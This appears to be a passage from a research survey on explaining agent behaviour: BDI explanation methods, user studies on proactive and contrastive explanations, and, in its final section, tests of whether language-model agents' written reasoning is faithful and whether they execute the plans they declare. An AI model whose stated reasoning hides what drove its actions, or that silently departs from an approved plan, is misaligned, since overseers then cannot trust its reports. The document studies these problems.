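A person who asks for an explanation usually already understands part of what the agent did. Dennis and Oren's dialogue is meant to find where the person's account goes wrong by comparing two traces, which are step-by-step records of the agent's perceptions, beliefs, selected plans and actions. One trace is the agent's own, and the other is what the person thinks happened.

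The dialogue begins with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something. It then traces an action back to the plan that produced it, the plan to the beliefs that satisfied its conditions, and each belief to a perception or an earlier plan.

In the rover example, a user expected the rover to drive on from the waypoint at step 17 and asks why it did not. The rover asks why she expected it to, and she cites plan 3 and its conditions. They agree that the rover had been at the waypoint since step 14 and had held its goal since step 11. She thought the terrain had been safe since step 6, but the rover replies that it perceived unsafe terrain at step 15. She learns the one fact she was missing without hearing about the rest of the trip.

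The user and the robot may also disagree about priorities. In another example, a robot at a nuclear waste store has to inspect both the barrels and a wall, and starts with the barrels. They agree about the robot's beliefs, but the user thought the plan for the wall came first in its list.

Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some step, there is a dialogue that attributes the difference to a plan one side does not know, a different order of plans or a different perception. Each dialogue may find only one disagreement, so a user with several misconceptions might need more than one dialogue.

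These proofs assume that both sides apply the program's rules correctly, but a person may forget a belief or misread a plan. Dennis and Oren's sample dialogues do not test this assumption, because software played the human's part as well as the rover's.

They designed the dialogue for completed runs, but a user could also try it before a run. She and the rover could each predict the next few steps from the same expected sensor readings, then compare predictions. If she had the inspection plans in the wrong order, she would find out before the rover set off for the barrels.

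### Explanations from the actual run

The coffee algorithm does not keep track of when things happened, which becomes a problem if an agent repeats itself. A cleaning robot may pick up rubbish hundreds of times using the same plan, and someone who asks about one occasion needs to know the robot's beliefs and goals at that time. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) solves this by explaining actions from a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs, the steps it carried out, and its plans with the actual details filled in.

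A separate program, the explainer, receives this information as the agent runs. A person or another agent can then send a message asking why the agent performed a particular action at a particular time, and receive the reasons in reply. If the agent did not perform that action at that time, the reply contains no reasons.

In their example, a cleaning robot moves to a new location at time 1 and picks up rubbish at time 2. The explainer gives eight reasons for picking it up. Five are goals nested inside one another, such as taking the rubbish away and making sure it gets picked up. The other three are that there was rubbish at time 2, that a plan for locations without rubbish therefore did not apply, and that there had been no rubbish at time 1, which is why the robot had moved on. All eight reasons come from the run, but "There was rubbish here" would probably satisfy most people.

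If the record lacks some of an action's conditions, the explainer leaves them out. Winikoff and colleagues argue that such gaps can make an explanation less detailed but not false. This depends on the record being accurate. For the cleaning robot, they converted the run into the explainer's format by hand. Their software recorded runs automatically, but they had not finished the part that selects and formats what the explainer needs.

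Their system works with Jason, a version of AgentSpeak that selects the first applicable plan in its list. The system's explanations therefore include valuings only if a programmer supplies the agent's preferences separately. Studies with people suggest that omitting valuings would be a serious shortcoming.

### Which reasons people prefer

In a survey about the coffee example, Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of Jo's behaviour. Participants preferred a concrete comparison of the options, for example that the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, and an explanation that combined a preference with a belief, such as that Jo had no money. An explanation with only Jo's goal and the belief that made his choice possible ranked lower.

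In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) tested the same kinds of reason with an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. They recruited participants through business school lectures, emails to students and social media. Participants imagined that they usually walked or cycled home, but that one day, as they were about to leave, SAM announced that it had bought a bus ticket. They then ranked five explanations that combined four elements in different ways.

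| Element | SAM's reason | Effect on the odds that people preferred an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to you | Multiplied by 11 |
| Belief | There was no bicycle, but there was money | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| Desire | SAM wanted to allow you to catch the bus | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| Link | SAM had to buy a ticket so that you could take the bus | Multiplied by 0.3 |

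The explanation participants liked best combined beliefs and a valuing. They next preferred the valuing alone and the explanation with all four elements, followed by beliefs alone and beliefs with a desire. They therefore did not simply choose the shortest explanation.

The result for valuings is strong, but the others are less certain because participants ranked only five explanations. Only one of them included a link, and it was also the longest, so participants may have disliked its length rather than the link. Only one pair differed in the desire alone, and participants did not rank those two significantly differently. SAM's desire was also uninformative, since anyone who hears that it bought a bus ticket can guess that it wanted its owner to catch the bus.

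These results matter for policy graphs too. Someone who hears that the delivery robot turned right to recharge may still wonder why it put recharging ahead of her parcel. Montese's planned work on priorities could help answer that. But participants in the SAM study could take their time comparing explanations, because the surprise had already happened. A woman stepping off a kerb may only have time to hear that the robot is turning right.

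### Why this and not that

A BDI program contains plans for the actions an agent rejected as well as the one it chose, which helps explain why the agent chose one action over another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, uses this to shorten explanations by leaving out reasons that apply equally to both actions.

Suppose the coffee-seeking agent fetches its own staff card and uses the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that Ann was out and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the answer needs only two of the six parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

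Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one was.

He then tested them on people recruited online. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because the participants failed attention checks and 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation and chose between them.

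| Scenario | What the system did | Preferred explanation | Significant differences in belief that it acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full (p = 0.005) |
| 2 | Mixed by hand because it had no mixer | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full (p = 0.04) |
| 3 | Flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none (p = 0.01) |
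| 4 | Flew towards a charging station with a low battery | Full | Lower with full than with none (p = 0.01) |
| 5 | Gave supplies to a first responder | No clear preference | None |
| 6 | Flew to a depot to collect supplies | No clear preference | None |

In scenarios 3 and 4, participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, yet those who received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. In scenario 4, the wording may also have confused them. The drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder, but one of the reasons given for recharging was that it had received no new requests.

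A contrastive explanation can fail by comparing the action with an alternative the person didn't have in mind. In scenario 3, Winikoff's robot explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." That would satisfy someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air, but not someone who wondered why it was flipping the pancake now. In scenario 4, the drone explained that it was flying to the charging station instead of charging because it had not arrived yet. Someone wondering why it wasn't going to the responder needed to know about its battery, which only the full explanation mentioned. Winikoff recommends letting people specify the alternative.

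Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Elsewhere in the paper, Winikoff swaps the two medians for full explanations, but both are still slightly lower than those for no explanation.

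A mistake in the drone scenarios may have contributed to the difference in trust. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanations, unlike the contrastive ones, cited a task of guiding a responder. Software selected the reasons from a goal tree and a person then put them into English, so either step could have introduced the error. Explanations drawn from an agent's program can therefore still give listeners the wrong reasons.

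Contrastive explanations also made people feel they understood the system better, but in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). Six independent tests would give at least one result below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time even if the type of explanation made no difference. Participants' ratings of explanation quality did not differ significantly between the two kinds in any scenario.

Winikoff treats higher trust as an improvement because both systems behaved properly. The study did not include a faulty robot, so it cannot show whether explanations would help people notice a fault.

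### Explaining the next action

SAM, the pancake robot and the drone explained themselves after acting. The coffee algorithm and AgentSpeaX are also defined only for actions already performed. But once an agent has selected a plan, it has its goal, the conditions it checked and any preferences it used, so a programmer could have it give these reasons before it acts. SAM could have announced that it was about to buy a bus ticket because there was no bicycle and the bus was quicker. Its owner could then have saved the fare by replying that she would rather walk.

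Forecasts further ahead depend on what the agent will perceive. At the start, the Mars rover can report that it intends to drive to the waypoint, drive on and drill, provided that the terrain stays safe. Its program specifies this condition, which decides whether the trip succeeds, but contains no estimate of how likely it is to hold. If recordings showed that the rover had drilled in 70 of 100 similar trips, a policy graph could give a 70% probability of drilling.

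These explanations are available only for agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions. If a company wrote a goal tree for a robot that had learned its policy by trial and error, the tree would be another hypothesis about the robot's behaviour that someone would have to test. Winikoff suggests using policy graphs to attribute beliefs and intentions to such robots so that they too could answer contrastive questions, though their answers would be only as accurate as the graphs.

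### When part of the agent has learned

A robot may combine a readable program with neural networks. Suppose engineers program a delivery robot to wait when someone is about to cross, and a network interprets its camera images. If the network overlooks a woman on the kerb, the robot can truthfully explain that it drove on because it believed nobody was about to cross, but it cannot explain why the network missed her. Dennis and Oren's dialogue would also stop there, because it treats perceptions as coming from outside the program and offers no further explanation of them.

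A network might instead choose between plans. If the robot could recharge or deliver its parcel first, and a network ranked recharging higher, AgentSpeaX could record that preference because it doesn't specify where preferences must come from. The record would be accurate, but it wouldn't include the kind of reason people valued in SAM's explanation, such as that one option was quicker.

In a third arrangement, the program chooses the goal and a network drives the robot. An observer can then tell from the program that the robot is going to recharge, but not whether it will turn right at a given corner. The observer could combine the two methods by adding the programmed goal to a policy graph's discretiser. Suppose that in the recordings the robot turns right on 95 per cent of its visits to the corner when it is going to recharge and on 5 per cent when it is going to the house, and that the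 two goals are equally common. Without the goal, the graph would give a 50 per cent chance of a right turn. With the goal, the woman would be told 95 per cent if the robot is going to recharge and 5 per cent if it is going to the house.

Some newer BDI agents use a language model to write plans while they run. Winikoff and colleagues warn that this may make the agents' behaviour harder to trace, because the generated plans lack a stable structure. An agent could still record each plan and the conditions it checked, but that record would not show why the model wrote that plan.

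## Experiments on what people want explained and when

A robot programmed with explicit goals could give many true reasons for a single turn, either before or after making it. Researchers have asked people which reasons they find useful and when they want to hear them. Most of these experiments measured opinions, such as how satisfying people found an explanation or how much they trusted the robot. Very few tested whether an explanation helps someone like a pedestrian on the kerb predict what the robot will do.

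### Purposes and other reasons

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran two linked studies for *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. In the first, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of 14 animated clips of traffic seen from above and responded to four requests about each clip. In one clip, a blue car turns right and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Participants knew where the car was heading.

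| Request | Kind of explanation | Typical answer for the clip with the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the car did | Descriptive | It turned right and waited at the crossing |
| Explain why it did this instead of something else to reach its goal | Teleological (by purpose) | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe |
| Explain how the scene influenced it | Mechanistic (by earlier causes) | Two pedestrians were waiting to cross |
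| Describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently | Counterfactual | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once |

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one clip, without knowing the car's destination, and rated 13 of the written explanations. The researchers left out the plain descriptions. They combined the ratings for detail, completeness and satisfaction into one measure of quality.

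Explanations by purpose (β = 0.09, 95% CI 0.05 to 0.13) and mechanistic explanations (β = 0.10, 95% CI 0.05 to 0.14) both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, so asking for a purpose worked no better than asking for a cause. Counterfactual explanations may have scored lower because the request was for changes to the scene rather than an account of what the car had done.

The stronger evidence for explaining decisions by their purpose comes from how the raters perceived each explanation. The more they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality, and the more they thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. References to other road users or traffic laws predicted these ratings less well. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything, including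 purpose.

People asked for a purpose sometimes gave poor explanations. For the clip with the crossing, "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06 out of 5, while an answer about the law and the pedestrians' safety averaged 4.8. A detailed mechanistic answer scored 4.78. Raters judged that 73 per cent of the explanations combined at least two kinds, so people seldom separate purposes from causes.

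The researchers told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much they referred to purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like explanations that refer to purposes equally well whether a person or a machine is driving. But the questions for the raters always called the car self-driving, so the experiment shows that people explain human and machine drivers in similar ways, but not whether listeners judge explanations of the two differently.

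Counterfactual explanations had done better in earlier experiments. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one in which an algorithm decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied when told that three units of alcohol would have been within the limit than when told that five units had put the person over it. Counterfactuals also made people better at predicting what such systems would decide. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a self-driving car as an agent with goals, and so want a different kind of explanation. They acknowledge that they did not test whether explaining the car's purposes helps people predict what it will do.

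### When the listener already knows the goal

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) found that people had little use for explanations that gave only a household robot's goal. The 33 participants, who were students, researchers and academic staff, imagined a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one example, the user asks the robot to load the used cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens the door, because it cannot open it while holding cups.

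Participants read at least three of six such scenarios. For each one, they rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
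| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues recommend concise explanations that give both the intention behind an action and the circumstances that led to it. Their ratings give stronger support for including the circumstances, since explanations that gave only the goal were rated hardly better than a bare statement of the action.

The two studies' results may differ because their listeners knew different things beforehand. The person in the kitchen had given the order, so she already knew the robot's overall goal, whereas the people who rated the driving explanations did not know where the car was going. If this is the reason, the woman on the kerb should find it useful to hear that the delivery robot is going to recharge. The robot's operator may already know that it recharges there and want to know why it is doing so now, for instance because the cold has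 drained its battery.

An intention-aware policy graph provides the kind of answer the woman needs. It is less useful to the operator because it does not identify the circumstances that led to the intention.

### Predicting that someone will be surprised

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how surprised they were by each action, on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The probability rose by a smaller factor, although the researchers describe participants as more than three times as likely to want an explanation. If they entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their model gives a probability of 42 per cent at a rating of 1 (not at all surprised), 71 per cent at 2 and 89 per cent at 3.

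A fair number of people wanted an explanation even though they weren't surprised. The estimates are less certain than they look, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the paper mentions no adjustment for this.

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues wrote a simple procedure to decide when a robot should explain itself. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect to follow it. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it beforehand and then adds it to the list. The kitchen robot would explain only once why it goes to the dishwasher first. If it later went there first for a different reason, such as a leak, it would give no explanation. The researchers built a working prototype but did not test it with people.

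A pedestrian who encounters the delivery robot for the first time has no such history with it. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) proposed a framework that relies on general expectations instead of a detailed model of each listener. They had noticed that their own software agents sometimes changed course abruptly. They nearly always thought at first that something had gone wrong, but on inspection the agent usually had a good reason.

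In their framework, the researchers distinguish explanations by purpose. Some inform a person who is getting to know the agent, and others prepare a person to help it, for example when it has little confidence in its best option. The researchers concentrate on a third purpose, reconciling what the agent does with what the person expected. They argue that this works best before the consequences of the agent's decision are apparent. For example, if a firefighting drone announces a diversion, its supervisor has time to send a different drone.

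They list seven situations in which an agent should expect to surprise someone. The delivery robot can illustrate each of them.

| Trigger | What the person expects | How the agent can detect the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from past behaviour | It will act as it did in similar situations | It compares its choice with its records | It leaves a street it has always followed |
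| Unusual situation | Normal operation | The situation is rarer than a set threshold | It stops in the road to let an ambulance out |
| Limits of human knowledge | It knows only what she knows | Its choice depends on information she lacks | It avoids roadworks that are out of sight |
| Broken preference | It will follow its instructions | Its plan violates one of them | It uses a forbidden path because the road is flooded |
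| Equivalent options | It will do the obvious thing | A very different action has a similar result | It takes the less familiar of two equally quick routes |
| Change of plan | It will keep heading for the same target | Its direction or target changes sharply | It turns back towards the depot |
| Indirect route | It will move towards its goal | Its real destination differs from its apparent one | It heads away from the house to recharge |

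The agent then gives the person the information she is missing. When it changes its plan, naming the new target may be enough if she did not know about it. If the agent has reordered goals she already knew about, it should also give the reason, such as one fire growing faster than expected.

Gervasio and colleagues tried proactive explanations on four people, who had to work out what a team of firefighting and rescue drones was doing. In one condition, the participants could see the drones' assignments and ask basic questions. In the other, they also received pop-up messages that explained certain decisions in advance. All four found the messages useful, especially for counterintuitive decisions or big changes.

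This supports the general idea but not the list of triggers. The paper does not report whether participants were surprised when the triggers predicted they would be, or how often a message told them something they already expected. A stronger test would ask people at each decision what they thought the drone would do next, and compare their wrong guesses with the triggers' predictions.

The participants also wanted to know the drones' overall priorities, and they strongly preferred saving people to putting out fires. Priorities matter because people may read a robot's choice as a sign of what it cares about. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes earlier research in which a robot did not help at critical moments, and participants then doubted both its willingness and its ability to help. People could have the same doubts about a drone that flies past a stranded group if they don't know it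 is heading to a group in greater danger.

An outside observer could use a policy graph for some of these triggers. If the delivery robot nearly always turns right when its battery is low, she can warn a pedestrian who expects it to go straight on. But she can't foresee most departures from the robot's past behaviour, because the graph predicts what it usually does in each state. Only someone with access to the robot's current plan can reliably warn people about behaviour that is unusual for the robot.

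### Speaking before acting

Zhu and Williams (2020) examined whether explanations given before a robot acts increase trust in it. Zhu's master's thesis, *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (2020), describes such an experiment in detail. Participants played a resource-management game on a computer while a small wheeled robot behind them collected coloured resources, turning to face whichever colour it was collecting.

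Each participant played three sessions, in one of three orders. In one session the robot was silent. In another it announced what it was about to do, such as collect red resources. In the third it also gave the reason, for example that the player was running low on red and seemed likely to need a lot of it. The announcements were recordings.

Zhu excluded 11 of the 32 participants, mainly because some had made mistakes that required the experimenter to step in. The table shows the remaining 21 participants' average trust after each session, apparently on a ten-point scale, and how much time they spent turned round to check the robot. The figures for checking cover 17 people because the cameras failed for four.

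| Session | Trust | Change from before the experiment | Time spent checking the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent robot | 6.7 | −0.4 | 4.2% |
| Announced what it would do | 7.5 | +0.4 | 3.3% |
| Announced what it would do and why | 7.8 | +0.8 | 2.5% |

There was good evidence that announcements raised trust. The data were about 8 times as likely if simple announcements affected trust as if they did not, and 42 times as likely if announcements with reasons affected trust as if they did not. The data were inconclusive on whether adding a reason improved trust further, with a ratio of only 1.3. Several participants said the longer announcements were wordy and unnecessary.

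But the trust questionnaire favoured a robot that talks. On three of its 14 items, participants estimated how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people, so a silent robot should score badly on these however reliable it is. If only these items changed, a rise of about 5.4 points on each (1.16 × 14 ÷ 3) would account for the whole 1.16-point difference between the silent robot and the one that gave reasons. Such a rise is possible when one robot never speaks and the other speaks regularly, but Zhu does not report the items separately.

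Participants checked the robot less when it announced its actions and reasons, and some said they no longer needed to turn round to find out what it was doing. The comparison with the silent robot favoured a real reduction by 23 to 1, although the analysis of all three sessions together was inconclusive. Checking less often may have left people more time for their game, but the thesis does not report how well they played.

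The experiment compared proactive explanations with silence, so it cannot show whether speaking before an action is better than speaking after it. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two timings in automated driving. In its four conditions, the vehicle gave no explanation, explained an action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and then let the driver approve or reject it. Drivers trusted the vehicle more and preferred it more strongly when it explained actions beforehand. The researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

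Du and colleagues' result is more direct evidence about when to explain than the experiment with the coloured resources. But they measured how people felt about the vehicle, so their result does not show that an early explanation helps a driver anticipate a manoeuvre or take over safely.

### Predicting a failure or explaining it afterwards

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), 186 people recruited online watched videos of a robot that was supposed to put a screw in a tray of gearbox parts. In each video, a researcher caused a problem by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the tray out of reach. Each participant saw all three problems, each with a different kind of message.

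- **Basic:** after failing, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task.
- **Reactive:** after failing, it named the step it had been unable to do, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one.
- **Proactive:** before attempting a step that was likely to fail, it named the condition that no longer held and what it would therefore be unable to do.

For the proactive version, the researchers manually added checks to the robot's program to monitor assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Whenever an assumption failed, the robot generated a message from a template.

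Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Problem | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also trusted the proactive version more than the reactive one, rating it 4.47 on average versus 4.08 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.003), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The basic version averaged 3.66. Asked to choose, 127 people preferred the proactive explanation, 49 the reactive one and 7 the basic one.

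These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because only the proactive messages gave the underlying cause. When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of people who heard the reactive message concluded that it contained screws the robot could not detect. Telling them after the failure that the bin was empty would probably have prevented this mistake.

Even the ratings of timing depended partly on content. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the reactive ones higher, at an average of 4.35 out of 7 compared with 3.76 for the basic ones (p = 0.005). The researchers suggest that people expect a message with little detail to arrive sooner. An experimenter could separate the effects of timing and content by telling one group the cause before the failure and telling another group the same cause after it.

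Earlier explanations are also not always better. Several participants thought it reasonable for the robot to try to solve a problem itself before reporting it. A robot that reports every obstacle immediately may call someone over for a problem it could have solved in a few seconds.

### What the experiments measured

Trust, understanding, prediction and performance can change separately. A pedestrian might trust a delivery robot more after an explanation but be no better at predicting where it will go. Or she might predict its turn correctly but trust it less, because she has learned that it doesn't wait for people to cross.

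| Experiment | Trust | Understanding | Predicting the agent | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and colleagues, driving clips | Rated | Rated the explanations, but not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, kitchen robot | Not measured | Rated usefulness, but not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gervasio and colleagues, drones | No scores reported | No scores reported | Not tested | No scores reported |
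| Zhu, coloured resources | Questionnaire, and time spent checking the robot | Not tested | Not tested | No results reported |
| Du and colleagues, automated driving | Measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| LeMasurier and colleagues, gearbox parts | Questionnaire | Tested by asking for the cause of failure | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these experiments measured whether people could predict the agent's next action. Alshehri and colleagues came closer in their ship-monitoring study, because participants had to work out where each ship was heading. Wang and colleagues cite a virtual search-and-rescue experiment that compared always explaining, explaining on request and never explaining. They report that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

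Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, used a dual-task design to measure how far people trusted a robot while they supervised it. Explanations affected trust at first, but after several trials the people who had received them trusted the robot no more than those who had not. A single session, like those in most of the other experiments, could therefore overstate the lasting effect of an explanation. The participants' survey answers did not reveal these changes in trust, so questionnaires alone may miss them.

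None of the participants in these experiments received explanations from an intention-aware policy graph. Wang and colleagues described the kitchen robot and its reasons in a questionnaire, Zhu played recordings, and the gearbox robot used conditions from its own program. The people who explained the driving clips inferred reasons from the car's movements, but they already knew its destination. In Alshehri and colleagues' study, a program inferred the ship's goal from its behaviour, but it used a planner rather than a graph of recorded actions.

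Scripted explanations are reliably correct, but an observer using a policy graph would sometimes announce an intention that the robot then failed to fulfil, and would have to express a probability in words. To test such explanations, a researcher could stop a recording just before the robot reaches the corner, give one group the graph's forecast and the reason for it, and ask all participants where the robot will go and whether they would cross. The forecast would have to be wrong in some of the recordings, in the proportion that the graph predicts.

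### The costs of explaining in advance

Every announcement takes some of the listener's attention. Gervasio and colleagues warn that people who work with agents are often busy with a demanding task, so explanations must be brief and well timed. Announcements can also save attention if they replace questions or, as with the coloured resources, glances over the shoulder. Du and colleagues found no difference in workload, but their participants heard from one vehicle at a time. On a busy street, several robots might explain themselves to dozens of passers-by, most of whom are not in the robots' way.

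The gearbox experiment could not show the problems caused by false alarms, because something had gone wrong in every video. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 50 of them. If its checks catch 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other tasks, it will announce 45 real failures and about 48 false ones. A worker who stopped to help each time would waste just over half of her trips, and might start to ignore the warnings. The share of false alarms grows as failures become rarer, unless the checks improve.

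Explanations may also lead people to trust an agent more than it deserves. Zhu points out that teams of people and robots perform badly when trust is too high or too low, yet the study counts any increase as a success. In the gearbox videos, the robot ran into trouble whichever message it gave, but people rated the proactive version as more trustworthy on a scale that covers reliability and competence. Some of that extra trust may be justified, because a robot that can identify a problem is easier to help, but people would be wrong to conclude that the robot was less likely to fail.

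Alshehri and colleagues found that an explanation can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive when people are shown only the evidence for that prediction. A delivery robot's announcement could therefore include a detail that would expose a mistake, such as "I am going to recharge, so I will stop at the blue post." If the robot then passes the post, anyone who heard the announcement will know to stop relying on it.

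Explaining a machine's actions by its purposes carries another risk. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may lead people to see the car as more human than it is, with effects that are hard to predict. A company could also use such language after an accident to draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

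## Language-model agents that state their plans

The robots in most of these experiments gave explanations that researchers had written or programmed. An agent built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, can write its own explanations. A program gives the model a task and a description of the situation, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. The model may also write a plan or some reasoning before each action.

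Suppose a programmer asks a language-model agent to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice. The agent writes that it will reproduce the error, correct the code and test the correction. Although this reads like a proactive explanation from the agent itself, a language model can write a plan and then produce an action that doesn't follow from it. A BDI program, by contrast, selects its actions by checking its stored goals.

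The programmer could look for an explanation in four places, and each could mislead her in a different way.

| Source | When she can read it | Example | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan shown for approval | Before the first action | "I will reproduce the error, correct the code and test it." | The agent may skip or reorder steps |
| Reasoning written during the task | Usually just before each action | "The payment code runs twice, so I will edit it." | It may omit something that influenced the action |
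| An account requested afterwards | After the task | "I edited the payment code because it ran twice." | The model writes a new text, which may be plausible but wrong |
| An intention inferred from recorded actions | Before or after an action | "In 80 of 100 similar runs, it tested its correction." | Nobody may have proposed the real purpose |

### Whether the reasoning affects the action

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026), citing work by Barez and colleagues, warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that do not determine the outcome. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. *RFEval* (2026) turns this into two conditions that an outsider can check from the text alone. The reasoning and the answer must take a consistent position, and inserting reasoning for a different position must change what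 the model writes next.

The shop agent fails the first condition if it blames the payment code and then edits the delivery code. It fails the second if it edits the payment code no matter what reasoning the researchers insert.

Another kind of test checks for influences that the stated reasoning leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the hint influences a model's answer, check whether the model acknowledges the hint. An agent could pass one kind of test and fail the other by acting on all its stated reasoning without ever mentioning the hint that led to it.

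*Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Claude models or added mistakes to it. They found that how much the models' answers depended on their reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a task in which written reasoning strongly affected a model's decisions. The study gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, paired histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and recorded whether the model moved it. In some pairs, the lock changed once before the decision. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated information, moving the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37.

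The researchers then supplied reasoning that contradicted the history, and the action appeared to follow the reasoning. This is good evidence that written reasoning can steer an agent when the agent needs it to work out the current situation. The evidence comes from only two small models and one simple decision, so it may not extend to larger models that can work out more without writing anything down.

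Other researchers have designed tests for agents that use tools or work in many steps. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) changes an intermediate result and checks whether the model passes the new version to a tool. Any mismatch shows that the model ignored or overrode the change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there.

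An agent may act differently when it is rerun even if nobody changes its reasoning, so an experimenter needs to compare altered reruns with unaltered ones. If the shop agent edited a different file in 25 per cent of altered reruns and 20 per cent of unaltered ones, the alteration would account for only 5 of the 25 percentage points.

### Whether agents keep to their plans

A programmer who approves a plan wants to know whether the agent will carry it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on household, web and software tasks. Each model wrote a plan, then worked one step at a time with the plan in its instructions. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the planned steps in the stated order. It ignored steps it couldn't score and allowed extra actions in between.

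| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Working websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three sets of tasks, which omits Gemma's 12 per cent. For WebArena, the text gives 66 to 69 per cent, which also does not match the detailed results.

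The test is strict because one missed step counts as a failure. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete 26 per cent of six-step plans (0.8⁶). Stated plans may therefore predict the next step fairly well even when scores for whole plans are low. As expected from this calculation, the agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven.

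Deciding whether an agent has followed its plan is also hard. On 100 household runs, two people agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The checking program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34), so the percentages are rough estimates.

Engineers can make an agent more predictable by having a separate program enforce its plan. When Oota and colleagues did this with fixed plans, the agents solved 52 to 56 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 15 to 54 per cent when the plan was only part of the instructions. They still ran out of permitted steps before finishing the plan in 27 to 46 per cent of tasks. Agents that could revise their plans during a task solved 55 to 66 per cent. Revision was more successful, but it makes the original plan a less reliable guide to what the agent will do, so a programmer who approved that plan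 would need to see the changes.

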